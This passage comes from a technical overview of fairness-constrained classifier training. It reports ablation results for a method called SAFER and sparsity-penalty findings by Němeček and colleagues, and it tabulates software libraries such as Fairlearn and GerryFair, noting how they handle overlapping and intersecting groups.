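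Removing parts of SAFER shows that the significance test matters most when few gaps are significant. On German credit, at a high penalty weight, training without the test raised the loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same loss as predicting 50% for everyone. On COMPAS, removing the test made no difference. On Adult, a large part of SAFER's advantage came from using a steep sigmoid instead of raw probabilities.

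If a group is treated unfairly but is too small for the gap to be significant, SAFER does little to correct the gap.

The groups in these tests do not overlap either. The number of groups times their average size almost exactly equals the size of the training set, so each person belongs to one group. The mixed-integer experiment of Němeček and colleagues, described earlier, is still the main 2026 test with very many overlapping groups, but it does not compare the gradient-based methods.

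Němeček and colleagues also tested a penalty on the number of features the classifier uses. The penalty set an average of 54% of the coefficients to zero when groups were defined by conjunctions and 76% when they were defined by linear thresholds, mostly with similar accuracy. With linear-threshold groups, it often noticeably reduced violations on test data. Simpler models thus seem to help fairness limits hold for new people, as finite-sample theory predicts.

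### Software

Developers can use most of these methods without writing them from scratch.

| Software | Method |
|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Reductions, with exponentiated gradient or grid search |
| GerryFair | Fictitious play against an auditor |
| TensorFlow Constrained Optimization | Proxy-Lagrangian, including smaller mixtures |
| Cooper | Lagrangian methods for PyTorch |
| humancompatible.train | ALM, SSL-ALM, switching and Stochastic Ghost |
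| fairness_training | Fairness layers |
| Fairret | Differentiable penalties |

Of these, only GerryFair searches for violated groups by itself. With the others, the developer has to list the groups. If a developer gives Fairlearn both sex and race, it treats every combination as a separate group, so it constrains black women and white women but sets no separate limit for women as a whole.
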